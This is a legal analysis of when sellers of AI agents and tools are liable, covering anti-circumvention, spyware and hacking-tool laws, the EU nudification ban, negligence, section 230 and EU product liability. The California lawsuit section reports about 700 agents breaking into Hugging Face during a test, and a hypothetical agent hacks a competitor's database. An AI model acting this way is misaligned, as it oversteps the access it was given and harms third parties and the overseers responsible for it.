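Some statutes make it unlawful to sell certain tools, even if no customer misuses them. These statutes apply their own tests instead of the substantial-lawful-use defence. Most cover only tools designed, adapted or advertised for a forbidden purpose, so a general-purpose agent usually falls outside them. The main exception is the European Union's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026, and a seller can breach it by leaving out safeguards.

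### Tools that break digital locks

Publishers and film companies put digital locks on their works, such as the encryption on an e-book. In 1998 Congress banned the trade in tools for breaking these locks. Under section 1201, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, selling a tool is unlawful if it meets any one of three tests:

- Somebody "primarily designed or produced" it to circumvent a lock.
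- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention.
- The seller, or someone working with the seller, markets it for circumvention and the seller knows this.

The second test is harder on sellers than *Sony*, which protects a product that is merely capable of substantial lawful use. Under section 1201, a tool must have commercially significant uses other than circumvention, and breaking a lock for a good reason does not count as another use. A critic who unlocks a film to quote one scene may be making fair use of the film, but the tool has still been used only to circumvent. In 2000 a New York judge refused to apply *Sony* to DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs.

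Section 1201 also applies to any "component, or part thereof", so in cases about digital locks a court may judge a part separately, which was disputed in *Nazemian*. A seller who supplies a skill that only strips encryption from e-books breaks the law, whatever else is in the package.

The closest precedent for an agent is *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that ran on the customer's computer and played World of Warcraft while the customer was away. The game's publisher, Blizzard, used software called Warden to detect and block such programs. The Ninth Circuit held that players who used Glider did not infringe Blizzard's copyright, so MDY was not secondarily liable for infringement. But MDY still violated section 1201, because it marketed Glider for evading Warden. A seller that advertises its agent as invisible to websites' bot checks takes a similar risk, although it could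 argue that a particular check does not control access to a copyrighted work.

Omitting a safeguard does not in itself breach section 1201. Under subsection (c)(3), the maker of a computing product need not design it to respond to any particular lock, provided that the product passes the three tests. Section 1201 also has exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. The security testing exception allows people to distribute tools for the sole purpose of authorised testing, but only if those tools do not otherwise violate the ban on access-breaking tools. This exception may be of limited use to sellers, because a versatile testing kit hardly needs it and a kit built to defeat copy protection may not qualify.

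Courts can normally award $200 to $2,500 for each unlawful device, so a seller of 10,000 copies could owe at least $2 million. Wilful violation for commercial gain is also a crime.

### Spying software

Section 2512 of the federal criminal code bans intentionally making, possessing or selling a device while "knowing or having reason to know" that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications (Justia, *18 U.S.C. § 2512*, 2021). A seller's good intentions are no defence, because the test concerns what the design is useful for. "Having reason to know" is a low standard for a crime, since it covers sellers who should have realised what they were selling.

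Advertising is a separate offence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, it is illegal to publish an advertisement promoting the use of any device for secret interception, even if the device has many other uses. A seller could therefore commit a crime by advertising an ordinary agent with "See her messages as they arrive, without her knowing", although selling the same agent as an office assistant would be lawful.

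Bryan Fleming, who ran a Michigan company called pcTattletale, sold a program that customers could hide on somebody else's phone or computer. It recorded videos of everything the victim did, and the customer watched them on a remote dashboard. Fleming promoted it on YouTube to people suspicious of their spouses. He gave a banner that read "#1 catch a cheater spy app" to an undercover agent posing as a marketer, according to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*. The agent then posed as a woman trying to install the program on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help. He had told another customer that the charge could appear on a card statement as a "generic computer scan".

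The website also mentioned employers and families, some of whom have lawful reasons to monitor a device, and warned customers against unlawful use. Fleming still pleaded guilty to one count in January 2026. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* quotes his plea agreement, which stresses that he advertised directly to people who wanted to spy on partners without their knowledge. The warning carried little weight against that evidence. But because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide how much lawful monitoring would stop such a program from being "primarily useful" for spying.

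The judge sentenced the defendant to the one day he had already served, a $5,000 fine and supervised release. It was the first conviction of a stalkerware maker since 2014, when the man behind StealthGenie was fined $500,000. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Record that she could count on one hand the companies that had faced consequences. Sellers of spying software currently face little risk of prosecution, though the statute allows up to five years in prison.

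A general-purpose agent also reads messages, but they are usually its owner's. To resemble pcTattletale, it would have to hide from the person using the machine and send what it captured to someone else. A bundled skill that did both could be an unlawful device by itself. Courts have mostly limited "interception" to capturing messages in transit, so a skill that copies old messages from a disk may fall outside this law, though it may break others.

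If a spying tool keeps captured messages on the customer's machine, its seller avoids one ground for a lawsuit. In *Luis v. Zang* (2016), a federal appeals court let a man sue the maker of a monitoring program that had allegedly sent his messages to the company's own servers. The seller of a fully local tool does not receive the messages, but selling the tool can still be an offence.

### Hacking tools

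The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty joined by the United States, the United Kingdom and most EU countries, commits its members to criminalising the sale of hacking tools. Article 6 applies to programs "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into a computer or damaging its data, and only if the seller intends somebody to use them for such an offence. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters rejected a ban limited to tools made exclusively for crime, which they thought would be too hard to enforce, and a ban on every tool that criminals could use. They chose "primarily", expecting it to exclude most dual-use products. Article 6 also excludes tools for authorised testing.

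Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime may opt out of much of Article 6, which covers tools made for computer crime, and the United States did so for tools that damage data or disrupt systems. The United States has no general federal ban on selling hacking tools, so prosecutors relied on accomplice law against Taylor Huddleston, who wrote the remote access tool NanoCore.

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader than the treaty. It makes it an offence to supply an article intending that somebody will use it for a computer crime, or "believing that it is likely to be used" for one. Supplying an article with that belief is an offence even if the article was not designed for crime and the supplier does not want the crime to happen. An "article" can be a program or data, so both skills and model weights qualify.

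Suppose that one in a thousand customers will use an agent to break into a network. If the law treats each copy as a separate article, the seller believes any given copy will probably never be misused. But if the program is a single article that 50,000 people download, some misuse is practically certain. The first reading is more sensible, because the second would make web browser developers criminals. The Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, tells prosecutors to consider whether an article has a wide legitimate market and whether its developers made it solely for computer crime. This guidance should protect sellers of general-purpose agents, but it does not bind the courts, and it is less help to a seller whose buyer has described a break-in.

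An uncensored model that writes attack code is not primarily designed for crime, since professional security testers need the same code. Neither law makes a missing safeguard an offence by itself, but under section 3A a prosecutor could use complaints about one as evidence of what the seller believed its customers would do.

### AI systems that make sexual images

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added the new ban to the AI Act. The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies may not place such a system on the market in two situations.

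In the first, the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of "intended purpose", reproduced in *Prohibited AI Practices*, includes uses that the provider specifies in promotional material. A seller could therefore bring a versatile image editor within the ban by advertising that it undresses people in photographs.

In the second, the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The seller need not have encouraged anyone or wanted the images to exist. This is the opposite of the rule in footnote 12 of *Grokster*, under which the lack of a filter cannot by itself make the seller of a product with substantial lawful uses liable.

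A general-purpose local agent that produces only text falls outside this second situation because it does not make images, video or audio. But if the seller bundles it with an image model that readily undresses people in photographs, and includes no effective safeguard, the seller probably breaches the ban, even if most customers use the model for harmless purposes.

The regulation does not clearly resolve whether the ban applies when an agent has no image model and its owner tells it to find one, install it and edit a colleague's photograph. The owner needs no technical skill, because the agent does the work. But the seller could argue that adding another model is a significant modification and that the image model came from somebody else. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines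 on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

Publishing an image model alone may also fall outside the ban, because the AI Act treats a model as a component of an AI system. A company that combines the same weights with agent software supplies a system, so it risks falling under the ban. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the EU to cover the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time, so most of the 50 were linked through search records or pages offering AI tools. The study does not show how many of the images were made with local software.

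Possible safeguards under the regulation's twelfth recital (an explanatory note that guides interpretation) include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. They must match the state of the art and withstand foreseeable circumvention that requires no significant technical modification. A filter that the user can switch off in a menu would therefore probably be inadequate, while one that fails only after a skilled user retrains the model is much more likely to be adequate. A seller that removes a model's refusals must find another way to block these images.

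Under the recital, a provider's duties also depend on how it distributes its product. A provider that keeps control through a web interface may need to follow up and report misuse. When users get round a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, taking into account whether it was released as open source. The seller of a fully local agent may therefore have less to do after the sale, but the safeguards it ships with the product matter more. The ban also applies to providers that supply a system free of charge.

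The AI Act's rules for users, including the ban on using such a system, exclude personal, non-professional activity. A man who uses software at home to turn a colleague's photograph into a fake nude therefore does not breach the Act, although the seller of the software may. He can be liable only under other laws.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A start-up with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000, which is a weak deterrent if nudification is its whole business. Enforcement may also be patchy, since only eight member states had named the authorities that would police the ban when Parliament voted in June (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026). The Commission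 has questioned Google, Apple and Meta about how nudification apps reach people through their platforms, but a seller of local software can avoid app stores.

The UK's offence on tools for making child abuse images is closer to the older bans. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. This definition covers a model that somebody has trained further on abuse images, but not a general-purpose agent, even one without filters, because nobody made or adapted it for that use. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers check whether ordinary models can produce such images, since the testers could otherwise commit offences.

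The table compares the six rules.

| Law | Test for the tool | Seller's state of mind | Maximum penalty | Can missing safeguards alone breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 1201 (digital locks) | Primarily designed for circumvention, little other commercial use, or marketed for it | Knowledge for the marketing test; wilfulness and a motive of gain for a crime | $2,500 a device in statutory damages; five years in prison and $500,000 for a first crime | No |
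| US section 2512 (secret interception) | Design makes it primarily useful for spying; separate ban on advertising | Knows or has reason to know | Five years in prison and a fine | No |
| Budapest Convention, article 6 | Designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intends criminal use | Set by each country | No |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any article | Intends criminal use, or believes it likely | Two years in prison and a fine | No |
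| EU ban on nudification and abuse-image systems | Intended for the material, or foreseeably produces it without adequate safeguards | None required | €35 million or 7% of turnover, with a lower cap for small firms | Yes, if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome |
| UK image-generator offence, as introduced in 2025 | Made or adapted for creating abuse images | No separate intention that a buyer use it | Five years in prison and a fine | No |

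### When are code and instructions protected speech?

EU legislators defended their ban as a proportionate limit on free expression, partly because providers of general-purpose systems need only take reasonable measures. A similar American law would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to punish speech. Programs and instructions count as speech in some circumstances, so sellers may invoke the amendment against both bans on tools and lawsuits by victims.

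The leading case on code is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeal over DeCSS. Film studios sued Eric Corley under section 1201 for publishing the program on his magazine's website. The appeals court agreed that code is speech, because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes a computer do something, and the court reasoned that Congress had targeted this function rather than any idea the code expressed. A law that targets function must serve a substantial public interest and not restrict much more speech than necessary, a test that is easier for the government to meet than the one for censoring an opinion. The court upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS or linking to copies of it.

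Agent skills make this distinction harder to apply. A skill may be written entirely in plain English that a person can read as advice and an agent can carry out as a command. Under the reasoning in *Corley*, a legislature could more easily regulate selling the skill for use in agents than publishing it in a magazine. Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code because nobody can read an argument in billions of numbers, though a developer could say that they express its choices in training. Courts have not settled the question. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat even a chatbot's replies as protected speech.

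Instructions for a crime can lose free-speech protection even when they are printed in a book. In 1993 James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The boy's father had hired him, hoping to inherit the child's $2 million legal settlement. Perry had followed *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin, including its directions for building a silencer and drilling out a gun's serial number. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

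Paladin relied on *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the 1969 decision that protects people who advocate lawbreaking unless they intend to provoke it imminently and are likely to succeed. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this rule protects abstract advocacy but not detailed help with committing a murder, even if that help consists only of words. The court accepted that the First Amendment might require proof that a publisher intended to assist criminals, because otherwise publishers might be liable for any misuse they could foresee.

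Intent was unusually easy to establish in *Rice* because Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. The court added that a jury could have inferred this intent without the concession, from the book's stated purpose, its marketing and its lack of any serious lawful use. Paladin settled before trial, so no jury decided the question. The concession limits how broadly the case applies, but a plaintiff might be able to prove intent without one.

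A skill that guides an agent through emptying an elderly person's bank account, sold to people who want to do that, is at least as exposed to liability as *Hit Man*, and the agent can also carry out the steps. An uncensored model is much less like *Hit Man* because it has many lawful uses and its seller has not written a plan for any particular crime.

The First Amendment would be a greater obstacle if a US state copied the EU's rule on missing safeguards, because that rule can punish a seller who never intended to help anyone commit a wrong. The state would argue that, as in *Corley*, it was regulating what a product does. Its case would be strongest if it limited the law to realistic sexual images of identifiable people who had not consented. A court would be much more likely to strike down a requirement that every model refuse to discuss crime, because it would also restrict novelists,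 researchers and journalists.

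## Can a seller be liable for unsafe design without intending misuse?

Neither negligence nor product liability requires a wrongful purpose, so a seller can be liable for an unsafe agent even if it never intended anyone to misuse it. Courts weigh an agent's lawful uses against the harm, which helps the seller, but those uses don't defeat a claim on their own the way they can in copyright law.

### What the victim has to prove

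A negligence claim in the United States has four elements. The seller must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable seller would. The breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be of a kind the law compensates.

Under strict product liability, the victim must prove that the product was defective but need not prove that the seller was careless. Both buyers and bystanders can generally sue, and the victim of a misused agent is usually a bystander. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, inadequate warnings or its design. Warnings do little to prevent deliberate misuse, since a fraudster already knows what he is doing. A missing safeguard is a matter of design rather than manufacturing, because every copy lacks it.

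Many states consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. This test comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law. California is easier on victims, who can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the harm. In the second case, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Copyright law has no such test, though at least one scholar has proposed adding one.

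The victim of a misused agent might propose, as a safer design, a model that keeps its refusals, a limit on how many messages the agent can send without approval, or narrower access to the computer. Some evidence suggests that narrower access is practical. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. This setup let owners grant access to selected services only, whereas an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach every file, password and service there.

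But limiting an agent's access mostly protects its owner, and a fraudster will give his own agent whatever access it needs. The agent's refusal of harmful requests is more relevant to protecting his victims. In one of the tests, an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email.

Fraud victims face a further obstacle in the economic loss rule. In most states, it bars negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses, with exceptions such as a special relationship between the parties. The shoppers who paid a fake online shop would therefore probably lose, however careless the agent's design. The rule would not bar a claim by a woman injured by a stalker who used an agent to find her address. It is unclear whether it would bar a claim by a company whose files an agent destroyed, because courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

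### Is a filter worth its cost?

In a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Under this formula, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company sells a device with a local agent and could spend $4 a device on a filter that blocks requests for help with violent crime. Without the filter, one device in 20,000 causes a $150,000 injury that the filter would have prevented. The filter's expected benefit is $150,000 divided by 20,000, or $7.50 a device. That is more than its $4 cost, so a reasonable seller would include it.

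Now suppose that half of the customers who would cause such an injury remove the filter first. The filter then prevents only half the harm, so its benefit falls to $3.75. Because that is less than $4, the seller no longer has a duty to include the filter. The table adds two variations.

| Invented case | Cost per device | Harm prevented per device | Does the formula require the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
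| Nobody removes the filter | $4.00 | $7.50 | Yes |
| Half of misusers remove it | $4.00 | $3.75 | No |
| A sturdier filter, which one misuser in ten removes | $6.00 | $6.75 | Yes |
| The original filter, which nobody removes but which also blocks lawful work worth $4 | $8.00 | $7.50 | No |

The filter's effectiveness depends on the share of misusers who remove it. Even if only 2% of all customers remove it, they could include most of the dangerous ones. On the original figures, the filter is worth its cost only if it still prevents at least 53% of the harm.

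Oddly, under the second row, a seller can defend leaving out a safeguard by arguing that it would have been easy to defeat. The victim's best answer is to propose the sturdier filter in the third row. Both sides would call experts on whether anyone can build such a filter to run on the owner's own hardware.

A seller that strips the refusals from a cautious model cannot use the $4 argument, because keeping them would have added no development cost and removing them took work. Its defence rests on the fourth row, the value of the lawful work that the refusals would have blocked. Security testers and novelists help its case here, as they did in copyright cases, but the seller must now show how much they benefit as well as that they exist.

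Courts rarely have figures this precise, and juries usually decide without any calculation whether the seller acted reasonably. The formula still shows how negligence differs from inducement. Under footnote 12 of *Grokster*, a copyright owner can't win just by showing that the seller left out a filter, but in a negligence case that omission may be enough to establish breach.

### Does the customer's crime break the chain?

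A seller whose design was careless can still argue that the design did not cause the harm. The victim must show that the injury would not have happened if the agent had been safer. The seller will reply that the customer would have removed the safety filter or downloaded an uncensored model from somebody else. This argument is strong when the customer was a skilled and determined criminal, but weaker when he acted on impulse with an agent he already had.

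The seller can also argue that the customer's crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so independent that responsibility passes to the person behind it. Courts have traditionally treated deliberate crimes this way. The main exception is when the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock cannot use this defense when a burglar comes in through that door.

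The general rule protected fertiliser makers after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. The center's owner sued several of them, arguing that an alternative design, with additives, would have made the fertiliser harder to turn into explosives. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, partly because the bombers had altered the fertiliser and the manufacturers could not reasonably have foreseen the attack.

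That decision is less helpful to an agent seller. Fraud and hacking are among the most widely discussed risks of AI agents, so the seller would have difficulty arguing that they were unforeseeable, and a customer may not have to alter the agent to commit them. A customer who retrains the model to remove its refusals looks more like the bombers. Strict liability also generally requires that the product reached the user without substantial change, which helps a seller if the customer removed its safeguards.

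A California gun case shows that legislation can determine whether a seller is liable. In 1993 a man killed eight people in a San Francisco office building, using weapons that included two pistols made by Navegar. Survivors and victims' relatives claimed that the company had been negligent in selling such guns to the public. The state's supreme court ruled for Navegar in 2001 because a statute stopped courts from weighing a gun's benefits against its risks. The legislature repealed the statute the following year. No similar law prevents a California court from weighing the benefits and risks of an AI agent.

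### Courts and software design

The leading software case concerns Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed. In May 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour, minutes after one of them had opened the filter. Many users believed that Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed of 100 miles per hour or more, although its maker, Snap, did not tell users how to earn rewards. The parents of two of the men sued Snap for negligent design. They alleged that Snap should have known of the danger from news reports, a petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit, and that its warnings had not worked.

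In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let a negligent design claim over Snapchat's speed filter proceed. Judge Wardlaw's opinion explained that such a claim depends on whether a product's reasonably foreseeable harm outweighs its utility. She also quoted a Wisconsin decision that requires manufacturers to foresee "all reasonable uses and misuses" of their products. The court did not decide whether the filter had caused the car crash in the case.

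*Lemmon* is useful to someone suing the seller of an agent, but its facts differ in two ways. Snap's reward system allegedly encouraged the speeding, whereas a general-purpose agent does not encourage its owner to commit fraud. The young men also did not intend to hurt anybody, so no deliberate crime came between the design and the deaths.

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied similar reasoning to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, aged 14, shot himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on the app Character.AI. His mother sued Character Technologies and Google for negligence and defective design, among other claims.

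The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. Judge Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. She distinguished the app's content from its design, and pointed to the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She treated the app as a product for claims arising from such defects, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

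This distinction fits agents better than chatbots. When a chatbot tells someone how to pick a lock, the complaint is about what it said. But victims of an agent that sends 10,000 fraudulent messages can object to its ability to send them without approval, regardless of their content.

The legal scholar Eric Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he objects that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, and argues that product liability should cover only physical goods. His first objection is persuasive for a character's mannerisms, which are hard to separate from its speech, but less so for a limit on bulk messages.

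Judge Conway also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker. The mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. Goldman fears that, on this reasoning, anyone who supplies a model for other companies' products could be strictly liable for those products. But the order required more than supplying similar technology, and the judge relied on Google's close involvement.

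*Garcia* is a ruling on what a complaint must allege, and no higher court reviewed it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

Other courts may still refuse to treat online platforms as products. In March 2026, victims won a case in California after a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but the court would not extend product liability to the companies' platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Lawyers writing on the legal publishing site Mondaq observed in early 2026 that courts had adopted no general theory of duty or defect for AI, and that causation remained central.

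### The difference a local product makes

Character.AI, Snapchat and YouTube all depend on their companies' servers, so their owners can plausibly call them services. The seller of a local agent has a weaker argument that it provides a service. If it ships the agent on a small computer, it sells a physical object. A download is less clearly a product, but it resembles one more than a continuing service does.

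A seller's lack of control over an agent after the sale can help it when a court considers its duty of care. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway cited a Florida rule that a defendant "must be in a position to control the risk". The company behind a hosted app can usually still control the risk after the sale, but the seller of a fully local agent may not be able to.

That helps against a claim that the seller should have stopped a particular customer, but it helps little against a claim about the original design, because the seller chose the default model, the tools and the limits on them before the device shipped. Judge Conway found that the defendants in *Garcia* had created a foreseeable risk, which they could control, "by releasing Character A.I. to the public". The same could be true of someone who sells a locally run agent, at the time of sale.

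Lawsuits over violent crimes by ChatGPT users may soon test both kinds of claim. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Another suit alleges that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a third suit, about a man who killed his mother and himself, but that decision only concerned a parallel case in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

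The seller of a fully local agent never receives the conversations, so it could argue more convincingly than OpenAI that it didn't know what a customer planned. But a plaintiff who claims the design was unsafe doesn't need to prove that the seller knew. The plaintiff only needs to show that the seller should have foreseen this kind of misuse and could have made it less likely at a reasonable cost.

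Many of the other cases concern harm to users themselves. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such lawsuits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave people information on how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI released it without adequate testing.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which about 700 of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

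The complaint alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, but the reported claims do not include product liability. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

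Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He argues that OpenAI had warned about AI-driven cyberattacks for years, yet tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The state also alleges that, during testing, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards that it includes in its public releases (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem.

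The seller of a local agent is in a very different position, because OpenAI ran the agents itself, on systems it controlled, and no customer chose to attack anyone. Even if California wins, the decision will not establish that a seller is liable for what buyers do with agents on their own computers.

The suit is still relevant to such a seller for two reasons. First, a company's own warnings about misuse can become evidence that it foresaw the harm, and sellers of agents publish many warnings. Second, the state can seek penalties for deceptive practices without an injured victim, so the economic loss rule doesn't block its claim. A seller that advertises "built-in protection against criminal use" but ships a filter that barely works could be vulnerable to such a claim even if nobody can prove that the filter's failure caused a particular crime.

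Nuisance is a less certain basis for liability. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint makers liable for lead in old houses because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing the danger. A claim that requires promotion is closer to inducement than to ordinary negligence.

According to PPC Land (2026), Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The suit concerns the safety of ChatGPT as the public uses it, so sellers would learn more from a ruling on those two counts than they are likely to learn from the California case.

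### Section 230

American internet companies often defend themselves with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This is why people generally cannot sue a social network over a user's defamatory post.

According to the law firm Day Pitney, the trial court in *Lemmon* relied on section 230 to dismiss the parents' claim, calling the Speed Filter "a neutral tool" with proper and improper uses. That reasoning resembles the substantial-lawful-use defence. The Ninth Circuit reversed because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product. Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe app without altering or removing anything users posted. Wardlaw added that the parents could not have blamed Snap for publishing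 other users' videos of speeding.

Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, thought that section 230 probably still applies when an alleged design defect results in content from third parties, and he estimated that most lawsuits are of this kind. Social networks would therefore keep considerable protection.

Section 230 would give the seller of a local agent much less protection. The statute defines an interactive computer service as one that gives multiple users access to a server, and a program that one person runs on one computer may not qualify. The agent's output is also hard to describe as somebody else's information. The customer supplies the request, but the model composes a fraudulent email, and a company that is even partly responsible for creating content loses the protection for it. Courts have not settled how section 230 applies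 to AI. A 2023 Senate bill that would have expressly excluded generative AI from it did not pass.

A seller that hosts a repository of skills has a stronger case for Section 230 protection, because strangers write the skills and many users download them from its server. But if the seller copies one of those skills into its own product, a victim can argue that the lawsuit is about the seller's own design, as in *Lemmon*. Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

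### California's AB 316 and the federal bills

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a customer asks for a market report and the agent breaks into a competitor's database to write it, the agent's developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

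AB 316 does not create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault. The law therefore changes little when a customer deliberately commits a crime, because the seller will blame the customer rather than the software. It also does not cover companies that only resell AI that others built, though a company that removed a model's refusals would count as having modified it.

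Mukherjee and Chang (2026) go much further in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*. They argue that agents adapt so unpredictably that nobody can reliably separate the human's contribution from the machine's, and that the law should therefore replace causation inquiries with strict or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors. Their argument is strongest for accidents like the database break-in. It is weaker when a customer sets out to defraud someone, because the person mainly responsible is easy to identify and a no-fault scheme would make the seller pay for its customers' crimes.

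Members of Congress have introduced bills that would expand developers' liability and others that would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. That would settle the question, disputed in *Garcia*, of whether AI systems are products or services. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish information about how those systems work. Because that protection depends on professional use, it would do little for the seller of a consumer agent.

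Neither bill seems to have become law, and any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term, in early January 2027, will lapse. Until Congress acts, a seller's liability depends mostly on state law, so the same agent could be defective under California law but not under Texas law.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still debating. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly defines software as a product, whether the customer downloads it, buys it on a device or uses it over the internet, so whether an agent is local or hosted does not change whether the rules apply.

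The manufacturer is liable without fault if a defective product causes damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's recitals, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration. Deliberate fraud is very different, so a victim may struggle to show that an agent is defective merely because it followed a criminal's instructions.

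If a claimant shows that a product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, the court presumes that the product was defective. A woman who suffers a medically recognised psychological injury after a colleague makes fake nude images of her might cite the EU's ban on systems without adequate safeguards. No court has decided whether that ban counts as such a requirement.

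Under the directive, the colleague's wrongdoing would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to her, because a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The manufacturer may be able to recover money from the colleague afterwards. The claimant must still prove that the defect contributed to the damage, unless a court presumes it did because the technical evidence makes this excessively difficult to prove.

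Control after the sale matters more than in most American cases. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a seller that can update its agent may be liable for leaving a known danger in place. The seller is not responsible if the owner fails to install an update it supplied.

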